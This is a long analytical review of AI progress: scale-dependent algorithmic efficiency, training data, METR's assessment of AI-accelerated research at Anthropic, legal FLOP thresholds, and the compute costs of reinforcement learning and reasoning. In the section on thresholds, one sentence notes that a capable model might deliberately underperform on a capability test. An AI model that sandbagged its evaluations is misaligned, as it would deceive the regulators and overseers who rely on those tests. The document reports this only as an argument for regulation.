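Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measured slopes to 1.3e22 FLOP, the compute used in a typical notable training run of 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's contributed a further 3.7-fold, and all other changes 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

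The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, which Ho calls heroic, and the answer is sensitive to the LSTM's slope. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the figure it was meant to explain. One of the people who pretrained GPT-4.5 has also described many ideas that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones, so greater scale can also reduce an idea's benefit.

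Even so, the experiment is a reason not to quote a single rate of algorithmic progress. If a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models all use the same methods, their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows about 63 percent a year only because the runs get bigger, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A laboratory with small runs would have seen much less of the historical gain than one at the frontier.

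### Davidson's correction

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays about the same. Forecasters often estimate how likely this is by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If that ratio, called *r*, is high enough, progress keeps accelerating. But if past efficiency gains came largely from larger training runs, they wouldn't continue at the same rate once the runs stopped growing.

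Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the size of the error depends on how companies measure their gains. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model on 1e25 FLOP and its best 2026 model on 3e25. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. Part of that gain comes from the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

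In this example, the correction lowers both the growth rate of efficiency and *r* by about a quarter. The error would be far larger if someone compared methods across a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson illustrates this with a mixture-of-experts design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run of 1e25 FLOP.

Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, so compute grows little between measurements, and he concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant obstacle to an explosion. Ho had taken the same research as a reason to think an explosion less likely. Their positions are closer than they look, because scale dependence can badly distort estimates that span the decade to 2023, like the 22,000-fold figure, but affects a company's own yearly comparison much less. Davidson asks companies to publish efficiency gains at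 constant compute, which would mostly resolve the disagreement.

### Better data or better algorithms

Ho's other explanation for the million-fold puzzle is better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that analysts call all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic", though a large part comes from better training text. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want the model to do. Millidge concedes that he is drawing on experience and offers no detailed evidence.

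Spending on training data fits his account. Surge AI, which supplies this data to developers, had revenue of over $1 billion by 2025, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. Companies can overpay, so the spending doesn't establish how much the data helped.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 on each of several datasets from successive years. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Among the newest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Changing the data mattered more than changing the model, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the era's progress was just data engineering.

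Scale dependence supports their caution, because a design whose advantage grows with compute will show little benefit in a small experiment, even if its benefit at the frontier is large.

Gundlach and colleagues find that better data could explain less of the progress, at least before 2024. They cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within threefold of one another in efficiency, although the newest reportedly gave a tenfold gain. They ran no data experiments themselves, and such experiments would be hard to interpret using their measure, which is loss. A dataset full of worked mathematics could greatly improve a model's exam scores while barely reducing its error on ordinary web pages. Millidge is talking about what models can do, so the two sides are partly arguing about different quantities.

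The case that better data explains progress is stronger for recent models. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that rise, but an advantage that appears only in bigger runs can't. Better data probably accounts for a large part of recent benchmark gains, though nobody has a good estimate of its share.

Anyone can copy a published design, but a private collection of training tasks is hard to copy and even harder for outsiders to see. Two laboratories with identical clusters and similar designs may therefore produce very different models, which limits what outsiders can infer from a FLOP count.

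### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organization, work at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

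The published evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

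*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that data from public models alone could still be interpreted as one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that interpretation hard to maintain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. An analyst who followed only Anthropic's FLOP totals would therefore have missed the acceleration.

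If effective compute grows at twice its old pace while training compute grows at its old rate, the pace of efficiency gains must more than double. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so efficiency has to make up the whole difference. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose, hypothetically, that training compute had been growing 3-fold a year and efficiency 4-fold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, or growing 144-fold. With training compute still growing 3-fold, efficiency must grow 48-fold a year, which is 2.8 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3 times.

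Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so their labour has to speed up by more than efficiency gains do. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now work perhaps ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

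The weakest part of the assessment is its estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI doing research. METR guesses a majority, perhaps 80 percent, but describes this judgement as substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips' contribution separately cuts AI's share to less than half. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both quadruple, progress quadruples, and the extra compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A defender of METR's figure could reply that Anthropic would not have needed the extra chips without AI, in which case the dispute is about how to assign credit for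 a joint effect.

Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled it either.

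METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

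The public evidence makes some acceleration likely. The figure of two depends largely on trust in METR's judgement of documents that others cannot read, and the 80 percent depends on it even more.

### FLOP thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

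California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 1e26 operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its most demanding requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Both thresholds stay fixed while training changes, and this causes two opposite errors. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a training run above the threshold, including developers well behind the frontier. GPT-4, for example, is over the European threshold but is now far weaker than the best models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. Grok 3 is now almost as far behind.

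Better methods cause the other error by letting capable models fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1e26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer would need only 1e25 FLOP in about two years. At Ho's tenfold rate, this would take one year, and at twofold a little over three. Distillation shortens these times if the law doesn't count the larger model's compute.

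Changing the threshold does not fix both problems. Raising it would exclude old, inefficient models but also miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

It is hard even to count the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP ends around the middle of 2025, and the number must be much higher now. Public estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and probably GPT-4.5 above 1e26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly above it too, given the hardware behind it, and Claude Mythos and Fable may be as well.

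In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of about 10 and 80. Its median projection by 2030 was 235 models, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. These projections count each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, count as one model. A law that treated every released version as a separate model would cover more.

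McCandlish's disclosure is a practical reason to set the threshold at 1e25 FLOP. If some frontier Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP, California's definition misses models that lawmakers surely meant to include. A threshold ten times lower would probably cover most of them. It would also cover many unremarkable models, though a revenue test like California's could spare small developers the heavier duties. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would offset the lower threshold in about two years.

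Compute thresholds err in both directions, but the main argument for using them instead of capability tests is that a regulator can apply them before a model exists. A developer has to decide how many chips to reserve and for how long, so it knows roughly how many FLOP a training run will take before the run starts. The AI Act uses this by requiring notice within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will cross the threshold. Benchmark scores are available only after training, when someone may already have stolen the model or used it inside the company, and scaling laws can't forecast which abilities will appear. A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, but that wouldn't change its FLOP count.

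That is a good reason to use compute as a first filter and then test the finished model. It is a weaker reason to think that danger begins at 1e26 FLOP or any other threshold. Tadepalli instead favours rules on a company's total research compute, because experiments drive much of the progress and a limit on single training runs doesn't restrict them.

Lowering the compute threshold also makes training runs harder to check from outside. A 90-day run of 1e25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s and less than 5 megawatts, a tenth of what a 1e26 run of the same length needs, and from the air the building would look like any other data centre. A regulator would have to rely on records from the developer or from whoever rented out the chips.

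## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on reasoning

California's threshold includes reinforcement learning (RL) in training compute, but outsiders know far less about RL compute than about pretraining compute. Developers also use RL to teach models to reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute every time the model runs.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical RL step. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems, and a program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the average for the same problem, and lowers it for the tokens in attempts that scored below.

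If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Many recipes also divide by the standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and must keep finding harder ones as it improves.

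In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the model trains on every attempt. Generation usually takes most of the chip time, though, because the chips produce one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory.

The invented model from the first section has 100 billion active parameters. If a step uses 768 attempts of 14,336 tokens each (the usual maximum length in Khatri and colleagues' work), writing them takes 2.2e18 FLOP and learning from them takes 6.6e18. If the chips reach 5 percent utilisation while writing and 40 percent while learning, writing takes 73 percent of the chip time. That share rises to 84 percent if the developer discards half the attempts before learning because all 16 attempts at the same problem got the same score. Khatri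 and colleagues reduced the waste by giving the two jobs to separate chips. One group writes continuously while the other updates the model, with a limit on how out of date the first group's copy can get.

RL compute is harder to estimate from outside than pretraining compute because the number of tokens depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the length of the attempts and how often the developer reused the tasks. Suppose a developer disclosed that the invented model had gone through a million tasks ten times. With 16 attempts per task on each pass and 10,000 tokens per attempt, RL would have taken 1.3e24 FLOP, about a tenth of the model's pretraining compute. With 64 attempts and 50,000 tokens per attempt, it would have taken 2.6e25 FLOP, over twice the pretraining compute.

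Comparing chip-hours can misstate how much compute RL used relative to pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 H800-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. That figure is the ratio of those hours to the 2.664 million used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. If the chips reached lower utilisation during RL than during pretraining, the ratio in FLOP was smaller.

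### What longer reasoning costs

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It can try an approach, check the result and start again, and each later token can draw on all the earlier ones. The compute used is proportional to the number of tokens written. The invented model uses 1e14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer and 3e15 FLOP to write 15,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Running the model would take as much compute as pretraining it after 120 billion of the shorter responses or 4 billion of the longer ones.

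OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. On the inference chart, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line from around 20 percent to around 80 percent as compute increased about 100-fold, so each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points.

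Developers then increased RL compute quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, it grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart that xAI presented at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. On Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, o3 scores 4.4 points higher than o1, and Grok 4 scores 7.8 points higher than Grok 3. RL doesn't fully account for either gain. For example, o3 probably came from a newer pretrained model than o1 did.

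ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up RL could bring METR's 50 percent time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. The best models reached about two. The horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress did speed up, but the large increases in RL brought no very large jump.

### Curves fitted to RL compute

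Pretraining had scaling laws from 2020, but RL had nothing comparable until Khatri and colleagues ran experiments that used over 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They fitted the average pass rate R to this formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

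C is RL compute, R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of R0 = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 chip-hours, the pass rate is 0.40 after 10,000 chip-hours, 0.56 after 100,000 and 0.60 after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 percentage points and the second adds 3.

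The ceilings differed between recipes. The chips that generate text run different software from the chips that train the model, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones.

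Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that they also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, which matched the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. The size of the pretrained model therefore mattered more than any adjustment to the recipe.

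The 100,000-hour run was large for published research but small by industrial standards. At 20 percent utilisation, it used about 1.8e23 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of 1e26. The prediction also extended only twice as far as the data it was based on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such forecasts were reliable up to about that distance in maths but noisier in coding and planning.

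That paper also tested a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, with no ceiling. Both formulas fitted the data almost perfectly, so a run that stops before the curve flattens can't establish where the ceiling is. Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of tasks, as the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 illustrates.

### How RL depends on pretraining

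Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the two stages together in chess, where small models play well enough to be worth studying and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles, and an attempt scored 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

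Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), a model's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of RL. Models that had pretrained for longer also improved faster during RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5 percent when total compute was small to 32 percent when it was large. A weak model gained more from further pretraining than from RL, but RL became the better use of compute once the model was strong enough.

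RL improved how reliably models solved puzzles more than it widened the range of puzzles they could solve. The chance of solving a puzzle on the first try kept rising, while for the larger models the chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. This suggests RL mostly makes a model choose good answers it could already produce. But on hard puzzles, RL also led the model to make correct moves it had almost never made before, along with some wrong ones.

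A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern, so the result isn't unique to chess. But the largest chess pretraining run took only 6.5e19 FLOP, over a million times less than a run of 1e26 FLOP, so the 32 percent figure can't be used to decide how a frontier laboratory should divide its budget.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) and an earlier essay on RL that the shift to RL and reasoning is a bad sign for progress. He thinks RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, so most of its benefit comes with higher running costs.

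Ord's estimate of the returns comes from the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from 20 to 80. RL's slope is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 roughly agrees. A plausible reason for the difference is that pretraining corrects the model on every token, while an RL attempt of thousands of tokens may yield a single right-or-wrong signal.

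At first, developers could scale up RL with little increase in total training compute, as was the case for GPT-5, because RL started from such a small base. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers might get one more tenfold increase that adds little to the total, after which they would have to rely on longer reasoning.

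Ord then tried to measure the cost of longer reasoning, using a METR chart of how far each model's time horizon rises as its budget per task grows. He divided the budget by the length of task the model could do with it to get a price per hour of human work. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its curve flattened. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that "unsustainably increasing inference compute" explains part of METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices for OpenAI's models from those of o1, an expensive model.

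### The replies

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that RL improves performance largely through longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on slopes that Ord measured from a few points plotted on axes without numbers. The slope also depends on the training recipe. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of a standard method. If a better recipe doubled the slope on Ord's chart, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't establish the true figure, but they do show that Ord's number describes OpenAI's early methods and can't be a constant of RL.

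Epoch AI also points out that an ability rarely stays expensive, and makes a rough estimate that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Benchmarks may exaggerate this decline, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than in real work.

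The most direct answer to Ord's claim about running costs comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the claim, and Redwood has also published a more detailed study of METR's data. For each model, the study looked at tasks the model had solved that were close in length to its time horizon, and compared the cost of the model's tokens with what a person's time would have cost. For current frontier models, the tokens cost about 3 percent as much as the person's time, and this ratio had not risen as time horizons grew.

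The study also estimated how fast the horizon would have grown if spending on each task had been capped at a set fraction of the human cost. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with no cap or with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost, so expensive reasoning on a few long tasks can't explain the trend.

Redwood Research attributes the disagreement to how Ord calculated hourly costs. A model's 50 percent horizon depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget for reaching that horizon has to cover those tasks too. Ord divided this larger budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of over $10. By Redwood's calculation, the method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, and an error that varies this much could easily create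 a false trend.

Redwood's figures are also open to bias, because the tasks a model solves may be the cheaper ones. Counting failed attempts raised the ratio for o1 and o3 but produced no upward trend. Redwood has the stronger argument on whether AI work is becoming less affordable, but its findings don't show that inference compute per task stayed the same. If the ratio is constant while the horizon doubles every three months, the cost of a task at the horizon rises 16-fold in a year for both the model and the human. The study also measures cost in dollars, which buy more FLOP as chips improve.

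### The acceleration of 2024

If RL and reasoning were a substantial new source of progress, their arrival should have made capability measures rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

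Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the measures best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning gained about 6.

Progress on WeirdML V2 had not sped up, and a single straight line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their RL on that kind of work. That would explain the difference, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

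The other three measures consist mostly of programming and maths, where programs can check answers and RL is easiest. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. The test also can't separate the effects of RL and longer reasoning, because developers increased both within a few months of each other. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the individual measures about as well as the pair of lines, so the date and size of the change are less certain than the two-line fit suggests.

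### One doubling at each laboratory

In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. The two laboratories each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice.

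The scores that Epoch AI publishes allow a rough check. The rates below come from the first and last model in each row.

| | First model (ECI) | Last model (ECI) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, without reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.6) | 5.8 |
| OpenAI, with reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 15.6 |
| Anthropic, earlier | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 12.9 |
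| Anthropic, later | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22.4 |

The pattern appears in the data, but Anthropic's half of it depends heavily on which model ends the last row. Claude Opus 4.8 came out twelve days before Fable 5 and scored 157.7. If the last row ended with Opus 4.8, the rate would be 16.4 points a year, only about 1.3 times the earlier rate.

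Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with research. Nobody explained OpenAI's acceleration that way in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should need a different cause from OpenAI's, and suggests that Anthropic began large-scale RL for reasoning later.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but this doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because raising RL compute from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute would barely change the total. A better objection is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, about the same jump as from GPT-4o to o1-mini, yet the faster pace didn't begin until months later. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore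 requires Anthropic to have kept its RL small until late 2025, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) makes a related argument from OpenAI's own report on AI-assisted research. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools and tokens about tenfold after July 2026. If such tools had caused Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI should be speeding up sharply too, unless it uses them very differently. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This is evidence against research automation as the main cause, but it is weak so far, because a change in how researchers worked in the summer might not affect released models until the following year.

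Model size is another possible explanation. dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's internal scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit a jump when the company moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.63 times the earlier pace. The sensitivity of the table's last row is consistent with this explanation, since Fable is one of Anthropic's larger models and Opus 4.8 is not. The public data are not enough to choose between these explanations, and more than one may be right.

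### A single catch-up or a lasting source of gains

If RL had improved models only because its compute was catching up from a low base, progress should have slowed once RL compute approached pretraining compute. At the estimated growth rate of tenfold every four months, RL compute would go from 1 percent of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. OpenAI's models gained 11.5 ECI points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12.2 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so there was no sign of a slowdown by April 2026.

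That is less favourable to RL than it looks. OpenAI's pretraining seems to have started improving again with GPT-5.3, and this may account for much of the progress in the second period. The chess experiments also suggest that the effects of pretraining and RL are hard to separate, since a better pretrained model gains more from the same amount of RL.

Developers very probably could make such a large increase in RL compute at little extra cost only once. A developer that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining cannot multiply its RL compute by a hundred again while adding only a few percent to its training costs. RL can still yield gains in other ways. Better recipes raise the performance ceiling, as a change of number format did for Khatri and colleagues, and Epoch AI notes that much of the work since o3 has gone into applying RL beyond maths and coding. These gains depend on ideas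 and good tasks at least as much as on FLOP.

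## What pretraining loss shows about progress

Pretraining loss measures how good a model is before reinforcement learning (RL) builds on it. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same for Claude on December 4. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. Neither company disclosed how much compute it used to train each model, so outsiders still disagree about why OpenAI's loss fell faster.

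### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the figures to argue that developers should compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because it only has to record what it failed to predict. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the bits needed per token. A model with a loss of 0.90 could store a million tokens in about 1.30 million bits, and one with a loss of 0.76 would need about 1.10 million.

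OpenAI tested all 13 models in the record on the same held-out text from its own codebase, as METR's Cotra and Denain explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Private code is less likely than public web pages to have leaked into the training data, but loss on it measures only how well a model predicts code. The first two values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心.

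| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

These small differences add up over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.14 per token, the probability the model assigns to a given 100-token stretch of code rises by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

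Pachocki also links abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news, he writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further "transformative capabilities" should come between about 0.70 and 0.68. The mathematics claim is an observation about one model, which had also gone through RL. Nothing in the scaling formula supports his forecast of further capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

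### The change of pace in 2026

Cotra and Denain plotted the losses by release date and fitted two connected straight lines to them, leaving the unreleased model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and eleven months at the second.

The figure of seven is imprecise because the steep line depends on about nine months of releases. METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026), but even a fourfold change would be large.

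The flat stretch before 2026 also reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to smaller models with higher losses. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's best loss in a released model therefore fell by 0.034 in the two years to GPT-4.5, barely changed for the next 14 months, and then fell by 0.115 in the seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra. By this measure, the break in the trend is sharper than in METR's fit and comes a couple of months later.

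### What the fall would cost in compute alone

A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much more compute OpenAI would have needed if nothing else had improved. In the formula from the first section, loss is a floor E plus a remainder that shrinks as compute grows. With that section's invented exponents, the remainder is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Going from a loss of L1 to a loss of L2 then multiplies compute by:

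((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/0.15)

With a floor of 0.5, for example, the remainder shrinks from 0.40 to 0.26 as the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The ratio is 1.54, which gives 18 when raised to the power 6.67. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki lists this among the problems with his proposal, so the table is an illustration, not an estimate of how much compute OpenAI used.

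| Assumed floor | Extra compute, 0.90 to 0.76 | Extra compute, 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 18 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 66 times | 46 times |

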